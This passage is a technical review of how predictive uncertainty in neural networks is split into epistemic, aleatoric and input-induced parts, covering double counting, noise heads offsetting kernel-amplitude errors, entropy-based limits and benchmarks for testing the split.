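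The new quantities also don't scale like variances. For two classes and a small variance v in the difference between the logits, the epistemic entropy is approximately

½ v p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the first class. With v = 0.1, it is 0.0125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0003 at p = 0.993. An unfamiliar image can therefore have a large logit variance and still receive a low epistemic score, if the original network was very confident about it.

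When the logit variance v is small, the epistemic entropy is proportional to it, so one can divide the entropy among the sources in the same proportions as v. This doesn't work for larger variances, because with two classes the entropy can't exceed 0.69. The amount each source adds then depends on which source one counts first.

The diagonal approximation also affects the output probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. An error that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sampling positively correlated logits independently overstates the variance of their difference, as with the weights (1, −1), so part of the resulting epistemic entropy comes from errors that would have cancelled if the correlation had been kept.

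## What goes wrong when approximate parts are added

The three parts of the exact formula add up to the predictive variance because they all come from one model, a joint distribution over the true input X, the function f and the noise ε. In practice, people often calculate the parts with separate methods and add the results. The total can then match the observed errors even if every part is the wrong size.

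### One joint distribution

Every term must be consistent with the same joint distribution. The posterior mean m(x) and posterior variance s²(x) must come from the same distribution over functions, and both averages over the input must use the same distribution of X. The noise variance must include only the variance that remains once X and f are known.

The reported prediction must also be the mean of the joint distribution. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that the usual decompositions assume the best-fitting network's prediction equals the average prediction over all plausible networks. If the two differ by 0.5, the average squared error exceeds the predictive variance by 0.25, and none of the parts accounts for that excess.

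GAPA's regression method adds variance terms that are not derived from one joint distribution. Bergna and colleagues set the amplitude of the epistemic variance by a rule, propagate that variance with tangent lines, and fit the noise head to prediction errors. The terms can be added because they are all in the squared units of the outcome, but this doesn't guarantee that they are components of a single total variance.

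Adding the three parts can't reveal a problem, because any three positive numbers are the variances of some three independent errors. But those errors may not be the error in the function, the effect of the input error and the noise.

Parts computed from a single joint distribution can still be wrong if the distribution itself is wrong. For example, a Gaussian process with an unsuitable kernel produces parts that are consistent with each other but not with the data. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) notes that the posterior variance is then no longer an accurate substitute for the true error.

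### Four kinds of error

Errors in the parts affect the total in different ways:

| Error | Cause | Effect on the total | Effect on the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No term covers a source of variance | Too low | The part for that source is too low |
| Double counting | Two terms cover the same source | Too high | At least one part is too high |
| Relabelling | Variance appears under the wrong name | None | One part is too high and another too low by the same amount |
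| Cancellation | Errors in different terms offset each other | Small or none | Parts are wrong in opposite directions |

The first-order formula omits the interaction between uncertainty in the function and uncertainty in the input. This omission lowers the total if the function and input are independent. Dropping correlations between neurons can raise the total, contrary to the sign in the table, because a covariance can be negative.

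Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe two omissions in common estimates of the epistemic part. An ensemble trained on one dataset shows how predictions vary with the random starting weights, but not how they vary with the dataset. In a simulation with one input, the predictions of a ten-network ensemble varied less than those of networks trained on 20 freshly generated datasets. The estimates also omit systematic bias. If every network smooths over the same sharp bend, their predictions are similar there and the estimated epistemic part stays low.

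Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This is sensible for methods that measure disagreement between models, but not for GAPA, because its amplitude rule can make the variance too large as well as too small.

Adding approximate parts can count the same variance twice. In the earlier anemometer example, repeated readings had a variance of 0.085 m²/s², of which voltage errors contributed 0.04. An engineer who treats the whole 0.085 as noise and then adds an input-induced part of 0.04 gets 0.125. Leaving aside the epistemic part, this total makes the standard deviation 21% too large.

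*Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, warns against counting the same error twice. It says that a known source of error should enter the sum separately only to the extent that it did not already contribute to the scatter of the observations.

The same rule applies when the sensor changes. If a cheaper voltmeter has an error of 0.006 V instead of 0.004 V, and the wind speed still changes by 50 m/s per volt, the voltage errors now contribute a variance of 0.09. The noise estimate already contains 0.04 of that, so the engineer should add only 0.05.

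Neural networks can also learn the effect of input errors as noise. *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) trained ensembles on data with exact outcomes and noisy inputs. In the simplest experiment, the outcome was a straight-line function of the input, so the correct standard deviation was the slope times the standard deviation of the input error. At the two higher noise levels, the ensembles' "aleatoric" estimates agreed with this value, although all the variance came from the inputs. At the highest level, where the correct standard deviation was 0.10, adding a separate input-induced part would have counted the input variance twice and raised the estimate to 0.14.

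The overlap isn't always so exact. The ensembles' estimates were least accurate for images with noise in every pixel. Across all experiments, including those with noisy outcomes, only 7 of 12 estimates agreed with the true value by the criterion Nevin and colleagues used. Subtracting the calculated input effect from a learned noise variance can therefore give a poor estimate of the true noise.

Double counting can also occur when a model is fitted in two stages. *A noisy-input generalised additive model for relative sea-level change* (2023) reconstructs past sea levels from sediment layers with uncertain radiocarbon dates. Like the noisy-input Gaussian process, it first fits a model that ignores the input errors, then uses the slope of that fit to add variance for them. The noise variance from the first fit already includes the effect of the dating errors, so it has to be estimated again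 with the extra variance included, as McHutchon and Rasmussen do.

A noise head needs the same precaution. Bergna and colleagues train theirs on a total variance that has no term for errors in the network's raw inputs, such as sensor noise. Adding that term only at prediction time counts those errors twice, because the head has already learned to include them. If the term is also present during training, the head learns only the remaining variance.

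This remedy requires a reliable value for the input variance. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) adapted a denoising method to data whose only noise was in the inputs. When the true noise variance was 8, the method estimated 32 with an ensemble and 75 with a Bayesian neural network. A calibration test of the sensor would be a much safer source for the input variance.

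Approximate methods can assign uncertainty to the wrong part. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues tested networks on increasingly noisy inputs and expected the input-induced part to rise most. With the first-order method, that part barely changed and the epistemic part rose instead.

Their definitions probably explain this. They label the variance of the predicted means input-induced and the average predicted variance epistemic, which makes sense if the method draws random inputs and compares several networks at each one. The first-order method draws no inputs, so the means can differ only because the networks differ, and the average variance is the squared slope times the input variance. If this reading is right, the two labels are swapped, and the experiment gives little support to the claim that input uncertainty becomes epistemic.

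Noise models that vary with the input can hide the effect of a poor sensor. *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) notes that these models don't explicitly use the structure of the input noise. They can still learn that outcomes scatter more where the function is steep, but they count this scatter as noise, so an engineer wouldn't know that a better sensor could remove it.

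Bias often appears as noise too. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that completes more than seven cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and varies slowly after that. The true noise was very small in the rapid section, with a standard deviation of 0.04 at x = 0.2. The networks had not yet learned the rapid cycles, and their errors there inflated the aleatoric estimate while the epistemic estimate stayed low. An engineer relying on these estimates would conclude that more data from that section would be of little use, although it would probably help most there.

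### How a noise head offsets a wrong epistemic part

Training a noise head on the total predictably causes cancellation. For example, suppose a group of inputs with similar features are all measured exactly. If the true noise variance is 1.0 and the frozen network's predictions are off by 0.71, the squared bias is 0.5 and the average squared residual is 1.5.

A flexible noise head learns whatever the epistemic part leaves over from this 1.5:

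| Epistemic part | Noise head | Total | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.622 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.622 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.641 |

Only the second row has the correct parts, but the first three rows have the same likelihood and would have the same value for any other score that depends only on the prediction and its total variance. A fault shows up in the total only when the epistemic part exceeds 1.5, because the noise head can't produce a negative variance to compensate. Even then the evidence is weak, since the negative log-likelihood rises by only 0.02 in the last row, where the total is a third too large.

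The offset is this complete only if there are enough outcomes at similar inputs, the network did not train on those outcomes, and the head is flexible enough to learn a different variance for each group of inputs. A single noise variance for the whole dataset could offset the average error in the epistemic part, but not errors that differ between groups. A flexible noise model therefore improves the estimate of total uncertainty but makes mistakes in the split harder to detect.

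More outcomes of the same kind give a more precise average squared residual, but two unknown variances can't be determined from that one number. Repeated outcomes at exactly the same input make it possible to separate them, because the spread of those outcomes estimates the noise, and the distance from their mean to the network's prediction estimates the bias.

### The epistemic share depends on the kernel amplitude

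Changing the kernel amplitude is enough to move GAPA from one row of the table to another. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, describe how, for noise-free data, multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies the posterior variance by the same constant and leaves the posterior mean unchanged. With noisy data, the mean stays the same only if the noise variance changes by the same factor. In GAPA, the mean equals the original network's output for any amplitude.

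The epistemic part in the first row is 0.2. If one GAPA layer supplies all of it, making that layer's amplitude 2.5 times as large raises the epistemic part 6.25-fold, to 1.25. After retraining, the noise head's contribution falls from 1.3 to 0.25. The epistemic share therefore rises from 13% to 83%, although the predictions and the total are unchanged.

The amplitude does affect the total at unfamiliar inputs, where there are no outcomes to correct it, so an amplitude error that didn't show up in any test on familiar data can matter a great deal there. Suppose the epistemic variance at such an input was 2 with the original amplitude and is 12.5 with the new one. If the noise head returns the same values there as near the data, the total rises from 3.3 to 12.75, which nearly doubles the standard deviation.

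Nemani and colleagues say the amplitude is important for epistemic uncertainty but difficult to determine from training data alone. Naslidnyk and colleagues compare fitting it by maximum likelihood, which here means maximising the marginal likelihood, with fitting it by cross-validation, which chooses the value that best predicts each observation from the others.

In one example, the true function was smoother than the kernel assumed. Maximum likelihood multiplied the original variance by 0.067 and cross-validation by 0.019, so the two epistemic variances differed by a factor of 3.5. The intervals from cross-validation appeared well calibrated, and those from maximum likelihood were unnecessarily wide. For a function rougher than the kernel assumed, the two multipliers were much closer, at 3.7 and 4.8.

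Naslidnyk and colleagues also prove that cross-validation can give well-calibrated intervals for a broader class of functions. Their proof covers one kernel with a single input and noise-free data, so it doesn't show which method is better for a neural network.

Neither method could set GAPA's amplitude from the stored activations, so a useful estimate needs real outcomes. Both methods rely on the differences between the observations and the prior mean. GAPA makes all of these differences zero, so the estimated amplitude would also be zero.

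Stricter definitions of calibration don't determine the amplitude either. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, points out that ordinary calibration checks a classifier's average probabilities but not its epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau proposes "epistemic calibration" for models that return a distribution of probabilities for each input. This requires that, among inputs with the same distribution, the average squared distance between the sampled probabilities and the observed frequency equal the distribution's variance.

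That average squared distance equals the variance plus the squared gap between the distribution's mean and the observed frequency. If the means are right, the condition holds whatever the variances are. A model could double the spread of every distribution around the same mean and remain epistemically calibrated, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Hoarau's criterion can detect errors in the mean that ordinary calibration averages out, but it can't detect a wrong variance.

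### One total, three decisions

People usually split the variance so that they can act on the separate parts. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists three uses of the epistemic part: choosing which data to collect, deciding when to withhold a prediction and detecting unfamiliar inputs. In NeuroPareto, Fu and colleagues pass both the epistemic and the aleatoric variance to a small network that helps choose the next design for resource-intensive testing. A wrong split can change these decisions even when the total variance is right.

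Imagine a wind-farm operator who uses a predicted wind speed only if its variance is at most 1.0 m²/s². The current total is 1.5. New wind-tunnel runs would remove 80% of the epistemic part. A voltmeter with half the error would remove 75% of the input-induced part, because variance is proportional to the square of the error. If there is no interaction between the parts, the best decision depends on the split:

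| Epistemic | Input-induced | Aleatoric | Total after new runs | Total with new voltmeter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.28 | Collect data |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.83 | Buy the voltmeter |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.34 | 1.35 | Withhold the prediction |

In the last case, even both purchases together would only lower the variance to 1.19.

Suppose the last row is correct but the kernel amplitude is twice what it should be. The reported epistemic part is then 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the noise head compensates by learning 0.5 instead of 1.1, so the total is still 1.5. According to these figures, new wind-tunnel runs would lower the variance to 0.86, so the operator pays for them. The actual variance falls only to 1.34, and the predictions remain unusable.

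The type of network can also affect the split. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, trained ensembles of three types of image classifier and then replaced up to 30% of the pixels in the test images with white or black ones. The epistemic and aleatoric shares of the resulting uncertainty differed between the types. The same damaged images could therefore lead a user to collect more data with one type of network but not with another.

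### When an approximate sum is good enough

Many decisions depend only on the total uncertainty. The wind-farm operator can reject today's prediction because its variance is 1.5, whatever the cause. Jiménez and colleagues cite evidence that decisions to withhold predictions benefit from using the total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone. A method that gives a well-calibrated total with little computation is useful for this purpose even if its estimates of the parts are unreliable.

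GAPA often does this well. On the dataset of song release years, its error in predicted quantiles was 0.014, compared with 0.134 for the original network and 0.041 for the best alternative. It is fast at test time and quick to set up. For the small MNIST network, setup took 92 seconds, compared with nearly an hour for VaLLA with 200 inducing points.

A calibrated total can be trusted only under conditions similar to those in which it was checked. There is some evidence that GAPA's total remains useful under other conditions. When Bergna and colleagues rotated test images of digits and clothing by large angles, GAPA had a lower negative log-likelihood than most other methods. However, GAPA uses no noise head in classification, so this result isn't evidence that a noise head works well on unfamiliar inputs.

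The errors from propagating input uncertainty may also be small if the input variance is much less than the squared length scale. In the earlier linear example, where the uncertain slope had a mean of 2, the first-order formula omitted 0.2 of a total of 2.4, or 8%. With a tenth of the input variance, it omits 0.02 of 0.78, or 3%. Double counting also does less harm, because it can add at most the input-induced part.

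This argument applies to the total but not to the size of the input-induced part. The missing interaction is one eighth of the first-order input-induced part in both cases, because the two shrink in proportion. An engineer comparing voltmeters would therefore get the same relative error as before. A small input variance also doesn't prevent a noise head from offsetting a wrong kernel amplitude.

Epistemic variances can rank inputs correctly even when their sizes are wrong. If every amplitude in a single GAPA layer is wrong by the same factor, the first-order rules multiply every epistemic variance at the output by the square of that factor. The order stays the same, which is enough for choosing the most unfamiliar inputs. If the factor differs between neurons or layers, the order can change, because different inputs depend on different neurons.

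Ranking inputs by the total requires more. Suppose one input has an epistemic part of 0.2 and noise of 1.0, and another has an epistemic part of 0.6 and noise of 0.5. The first has the larger total, 1.2 against 1.1. Doubling the amplitude without retraining the noise head quadruples the epistemic parts, so the totals become 1.8 and 2.9 and the order reverses. Retraining the head would restore the original totals only if there are enough outcomes at similar inputs and the epistemic part does not exceed the correct total. Here the second input's epistemic part would be 2.4, which exceeds its correct total of 1.1, so the order would remain reversed.

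Even an accurate split doesn't always lead to better choices. Linander and colleagues cite studies in which separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not improve the selection of new training examples or the precision of medical image analysis over using the total. In their own experiments, accuracy depended on the total and the epistemic part together, and this relationship varied with the network type and dataset.

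They used this relationship to choose new training images, selecting those with the lowest expected accuracy given both the total uncertainty and the epistemic part. This rule outperformed common rules based on either one alone. Neither quantity needs the correct absolute size for this, because the network's accuracy at each combination of values is measured on labelled examples. The relationship has to be measured separately for each type of network and dataset.

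## Testing whether the parts measure what they are named for

One can test whether each part responds to its own cause by changing the causes one at a time and recording all three parts after each change. Simple cases with known answers show what a correct method should produce, including some changes in the parts that might look like errors.

### Changing one cause at a time

Suppose the outcome is y = wx plus noise with variance σ², and a model learns the slope w from n outcomes whose inputs are all known to be exactly x = 1. With a weak prior, the posterior variance of w is σ²/n. Let σ² = 1 and n = 10, and let the estimated slope be 2. The model is then given a new input whose value is uncertain, with mean 1 and variance 0.2.

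If the function varies first, the epistemic part is 0.1 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.12, the input-induced part is 2² × 0.2 = 0.80 and the aleatoric part is 1. The table shows the correct response to each change, assuming the estimated slope stays at 2.

| Change | Epistemic | Input-induced | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Four times as many training points | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
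| Twice the input variance | 0.14 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Twice the noise variance | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| Twice the noise variance and twice as many training points | 0.12 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.92 |

Doubling the input variance raises the epistemic part slightly because of the interaction term. Doubling the noise doubles the epistemic part as well as the aleatoric part, because noisier outcomes leave the slope less certain. To change only the aleatoric part, a tester has to increase the number of training points in proportion to the noise.

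On a curved function, more data can also change the input-induced part by changing the estimated slope. In the earlier example with one training point, that part grew from 0.02 to an average of 0.19 once the function was known. A tester therefore has to calculate the expected results for each problem.

For a neural network, the first test removes training outcomes near the test inputs and retrains. The second adds errors of known variance to the test inputs and gives the method that variance, without changing the function. The third adds known noise to the outcomes and retrains. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the first and third tests on classifiers. When there was less data, they trained for more passes through it. Otherwise the networks would have underfitted, and the test would have changed both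 the amount of data and how well the networks fit it.

Methods that store activations need one more control. Adding unlabelled inputs to the store should leave every part unchanged. GAPA would fail this control because its epistemic part depends only on the stored activations.

### Comparing the parts with a Monte Carlo reference

A part can change in the right direction and still have the wrong size. On a small problem, one can check its size against reference values obtained by sampling. This involves drawing 1,000 inputs and 1,000 plausible functions, evaluating every function at every input and calculating the parts from the exact formula. If the method under test lets the input vary first, the reference calculation must do the same.

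In the starting case above, GAPA's shortcut of evaluating the posterior variance only at the mean input gives 0.10 + 0.80 + 1.00 = 1.90 instead of 1.92. Detecting a gap this small from simulated outcomes alone takes about 300,000 draws, which reduce the standard error of the total to 0.005. Simulating that many draws is easy for a straight line but not for a language model.

The reference uses the model's own distributions, so it tests the approximations but not the model. To test the model too, one can simulate many training sets from a known function and fit the model to each. The squared distance between the mean prediction and the true function, averaged over these fits, should equal the epistemic part. For the straight line at an exact input of 1, both are 0.10.

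*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* compares its fast estimates with Markov chain Monte Carlo on synthetic problems. For the epistemic part, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 on a linear classification problem but 0.44 on one with ring-shaped classes. The method assumes the same variance for every weight but doesn't specify its value, so the comparison tests only how the estimates rank inputs.

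The same paper avoids using detection of unfamiliar inputs as its test, because that test assumes epistemic uncertainty is always high far from the data. The straight line is a counterexample. All its training points lie at x = 1, yet the epistemic variance at x = 0 is zero, because every line in the model passes through the origin.

### Checking the calibration of the total

The next step is to check the total uncertainty against real outcomes that the model has not seen. An overall check can hide errors that cancel between groups. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared eight techniques for estimating uncertainty when predicting blood pressure and detecting an irregular heartbeat from optical pulse sensors. They measured reliability both overall and within groups of predictions, and the group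 results revealed behaviour that the overall scores missed. The best technique depended on the task, the measure and the scale at which they assessed reliability.

Useful ways to group inputs for a three-part split are by the number of nearby training points, the size of the input errors, and the noise level.

Even perfect calibration in every group can't show that the split is correct. Swapping the epistemic value of 0.12 and the aleatoric value of 1.00 in the starting case would leave the total at 1.92 and therefore every score unchanged. Training a noise head on the total makes such errors likely.

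A tester can learn something about one part from calibration by changing that part's cause after training and refitting nothing. In the starting case, doubling the input variance should raise the average squared error by about 0.8. If the predicted total variance rises by only 0.2, the input-induced part is too small, however well the noise head fitted the original errors.

### The two-moons experiment

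Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues unexpectedly found that first-order propagation raised the epistemic part instead of the input-induced part. They used two moons, a toy dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained small networks on inputs with errors of standard deviation 0.1, then raised the standard deviation to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the test inputs.

Sampling random inputs instead did raise the input-induced part, though it also made the other parts noisier. The two methods differed more clearly in a regression problem based on the curve x sin x. Sampling raised the input-induced part without affecting the epistemic part, while first-order propagation put most of the increase into the epistemic part.

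Both methods were given the same input errors, so the difference must come from how they calculate and label the variance. This supports the earlier suspicion that the first-order version swaps two labels. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues also included a good control, an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights. It represents only one function, so its epistemic variance should be zero, but their first-order formulas give it an "epistemic" variance equal to the squared slope times the input variance.

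Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues consider the first-order split more consistent because only one part changes, although they acknowledge that it does not show the rise in input uncertainty. The method fails this test because the wrong part changes.

### Three Kolmogorov-Arnold case studies

Ju presents three studies as evidence that the SVGP-KAN can distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Each tests something narrower.

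The first reconstructs a simulated flow from measurements that are noisier in some places than in others. Over 409,600 predictions, coverage was within one percentage point of the target at one, two and three standard deviations. The errors divided by their predicted standard deviations had a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 1.01, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. This is strong evidence that the total uncertainty is calibrated on this problem.

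The correlation between predicted uncertainty and absolute error was 0.55. This is better than it sounds, because even a perfectly known standard deviation can't predict the size of an individual random error. With Gaussian errors, such a standard deviation would give a correlation of at most 0.80, and only 0.56 if it varied across the flow by 60% of its average. Ju generated the noise and knew its variance at every point, so comparing the aleatoric part with that variance would have been a more direct test. The reported statistics compare the predicted uncertainty with errors instead.

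In the second study, the network forecasts how heat spreads through a moving fluid. Ju started ten forecasts from slightly different temperature fields and fed each prediction back into the network for 15 steps. The spread between forecasts grew 2.4-fold and was 12.7 times as large in some places as in others. In the true simulation, a small initial difference stayed about the same size, so Ju attributes the growth to epistemic uncertainty.

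But all ten forecasts used the same function, the posterior mean. Only the starting fields differed, so the spread is an input-induced variance. Its growth does suggest that the learned function is wrong, since it amplifies differences that the true system doesn't, but the measurement didn't use the Gaussian processes' own variances. To test the epistemic part, one would start from a single exact field and draw different functions from the posterior.

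The third study trained a network to reproduce images of the digit 0 and then showed it sevens. In a test on 50 images of each digit, the variance in the network's Gaussian-process layer averaged 0.46 for zeros and 2.49 for sevens, 5.4 times as much, and separated the two digits with an AUROC of 0.964. The reconstruction error was also about five times as large for sevens, so a simpler score might have detected them as well. The AUROC depends only on how the variances rank, so it doesn't test their size.

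### What GAPA's benchmarks test

The benchmarks that Bergna and colleagues use for GAPA test the total and the detection of unfamiliar data, not the three-way split.

The regression comparison can isolate the effect of the epistemic part only if every method has an equally flexible noise model. A method with one noise variance for the whole dataset could score worse than GAPA just because GAPA's noise head adapts to the input. The fairest control is the frozen network with the same noise head and no epistemic variance. If this version scores as well as GAPA on familiar data, the noise head explains the improvement. If GAPA does better on inputs far from the training data, its epistemic part probably contributes something the noise head can't.

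### When the estimates rise and fall together

Most of the published evidence concerns two-way splits into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A 2024 benchmark of image classifiers by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh raised doubts about many of these splits. According to de Jong and colleagues, the correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.78 on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The two estimates ranked images in almost the same order, which suggested that they measured the same thing.

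A later study, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025), found a more complicated pattern when predicting fires around the Mediterranean from weather, vegetation and other data. It modelled epistemic uncertainty through variation between networks or weights, and aleatoric uncertainty through random noise in the logits. The table gives the rank correlation between the two estimates for all samples and for the most uncertain quarter.

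| Method | All samples | Most uncertain quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble | 0.77 | −0.64 |
| Bayesian network (Bayes by Backpropagation) | 0.91 | −0.56 |

(The caption to these results describes removing the most uncertain samples, but the row labels and the paper's conclusion imply that the last column contains them.)

Kondylatos and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as evidence that the models distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in difficult cases. However, selecting samples with a high total can produce a negative correlation by itself, because a sample with one small part is selected only if the other part is large. If two parts are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their correlation among the quarter of samples with the largest sum is exactly −0.5.

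Their test of longer forecasts is more informative. They trained separate models to predict the same fires from one to ten days ahead. The aleatoric part rose with the lead time while the epistemic part stayed about the same. One would expect this if older weather data are less predictive of the fire and the number of training examples doesn't change. They did not run the complementary test of changing the amount of training data.

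De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as a test because noisy cases are often rare, so the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties can be correlated. Strong winds, for example, are both turbulent and uncommon, and a correct method would report high uncertainty of both kinds for them. Forcing the two estimates to be uncorrelated would make at least one of them wrong.

This reply shows that a high correlation between the estimates doesn't prove a method has failed, but it isn't a sign of success either. If each estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with its true value, and the true values have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the correlation between the estimates can be as low as about 0.22. A method that simply reported the total uncertainty under both names would produce a correlation of 1.

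### Scoring the response to each cause

De Jong and colleagues replace the correlation between estimates with a score based on their two experiments. In the first, they trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. In the second, they randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels and kept the inputs the same. They used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a measure of how much true uncertainty the change had added. The uncertainty disentanglement error (UDE) is

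UDE = ¼ ( |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, scarcity) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, scarcity)| + |r(epistemic, noise)| )

where r is the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy caused by label noise or scarce data. Zero is best. The first two terms check that each estimate follows its own cause, and the last two that it ignores the other. Without the last two, a method could pass by reporting the total twice.

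The table shows the four terms for ensembles that use the entropy-based split.

| Term | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric follows noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Epistemic follows scarcity | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| Aleatoric ignores scarcity | 0.947 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Epistemic ignores noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
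| UDE | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

(For the pretrained ensemble, the paper is inconsistent about which of the last two terms is 0.985, but this doesn't affect the score.)

The epistemic estimate on ImageNet passed both of its tests. The aleatoric estimates followed label noise well but also changed strongly with the amount of data. The pretrained ensemble almost completely failed to separate the two estimates. Its three networks started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains why they disagreed so little and gave very small epistemic estimates. Other methods that add uncertainty to pretrained networks may have similar problems, although this result isn't direct evidence about GAPA, which doesn't measure disagreement between networks.

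The score has two weaknesses as a test of variances. Because it uses correlations, doubling every epistemic estimate wouldn't change it. It also penalises epistemic variance that rises with noise, although the correct epistemic variance should rise with noise when the number of training points is fixed. In the straight-line example, the correct epistemic variance is proportional to the noise variance.

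The second objection is weaker for classifiers that measure uncertainty with entropy. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) approximates the epistemic entropy by dividing the variance of each class's probability by its mean, adding these ratios and halving the sum. Suppose a model has seen n labels at one input, and the first of two classes has probability p. The variance of the estimated probability is about p(1 − p)/n, so the epistemic entropy is about 1/(2n), whatever p is. With 100 labels, the epistemic entropy stays at 0.005 as p moves from 0.9 to 0.5, while the variance rises from 0.0009 to 0.0025. De Jong and colleagues' expectation is therefore reasonable for entropies but not for variances.

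Toure and Stephens also tested the effect of label noise. When they trained a whole Bayesian network, their approximation was less sensitive to added noise than the exact epistemic entropy, but both measures became much worse when training started from a pretrained network. Toure and Stephens conclude that the quality of the distribution over networks matters at least as much as the formula applied to it.

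De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes whole datasets. A method could respond correctly on average and still split the uncertainty of individual predictions incorrectly.

### Limits of entropy-based splits

Some combinations of epistemic and aleatoric entropy are impossible, whatever the data. With two classes, for example, the two parts can add up to at most log 2, or about 0.69, so the epistemic part must be zero when the aleatoric part reaches that maximum.

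Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a second limit that applies when a method averages a finite number of predictions. If five networks are each certain of their prediction, the aleatoric part is zero. With two classes, their predictions can only split five to none, four to one or three to two, so the epistemic part can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67.

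The limit also affects networks that are almost certain. Suppose four of the five give the first class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The total entropy is 0.098, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 epistemic. This is the largest epistemic part that five predictions with this total can have. If 49 of 50 networks were certain of the first class and the other was certain of the second, the average prediction and the total would be the same, but all of the total would be epistemic.

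Christensen and colleagues show that the curves bounding the impossible region never extend beyond an aleatoric entropy of log(2)/N, where N is the number of predictions. These curves are proved to be the true boundary for two classes. For more classes, this is a conjecture supported by simulations. The limit is 0.14 for an ensemble of five. It is only about 0.001 for the 512 draws that Bergna and colleagues use with their language model, so this problem hardly affects GAPA.

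A small ensemble also underestimates the epistemic entropy on average, because its average prediction lies closer to its members' predictions than the average of an unlimited number of networks would. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, which repeats the calculation with one prediction left out at a time and extrapolates from the change. Comparisons of epistemic estimates should therefore use the same number of draws for each method or correct for the bias.

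These limits help explain why larger networks often show little epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million weights. As the networks grew, they became more accurate and more confident, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Confident predictions lie in the region where the epistemic part must be smaller than the aleatoric part, though Christensen and colleagues say that this limit is only one cause of the decline. Adding networks to an ensemble raised the epistemic share but had no clear effect on how well the two estimates separated. The aleatoric part often detected images from unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic part did.

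### Training the parts separately

One proposed remedy is to train the epistemic and aleatoric parts with separate losses. Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) note in *HybridFlow* that training both with one combined loss often inflates one at the expense of the other, and that errors from a poor fit count as aleatoric. They therefore train a separate model of the outcome's distribution first and take the aleatoric part from it. This keeps the parts from offsetting each other during training, but any pattern the separate model fails to learn will still count as noise.

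In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train a network that predicts intermediate labels from a text, such as whether a restaurant review is positive about the food, before predicting the final answer. The aleatoric part is the output of a head trained to predict how much human annotators disagreed about each label. The epistemic part is the output of a second head, trained to predict the network's own error. The two heads share no trainable weights and receive different features from a frozen language model.

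On five datasets, the correlation between the parts was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Accuracy was about the same. The aleatoric estimates also followed the measured ambiguity more closely. On restaurant reviews, for example, their correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.74, compared with 0.41 for an ensemble.

The low correlation between the parts in the main results is less impressive than it looks, because training included a penalty that directly pushes it towards zero. Without the penalty, the correlation was still only 0.12 to 0.23 in 24 runs on the restaurant reviews, so the separate heads and targets clearly help keep it low. But if ambiguous texts are also rare in the training data, correct estimates of the two parts should be correlated.

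The match with annotator disagreement is better evidence for the aleatoric part. Labels from several people for the same text are like repeated measurements at the same input, so they can identify noise without relying on the model. The method therefore needs several labels per input, which many applications lack. On two of the five datasets, ambiguity was instead estimated from how often different answers occurred in a body of text.

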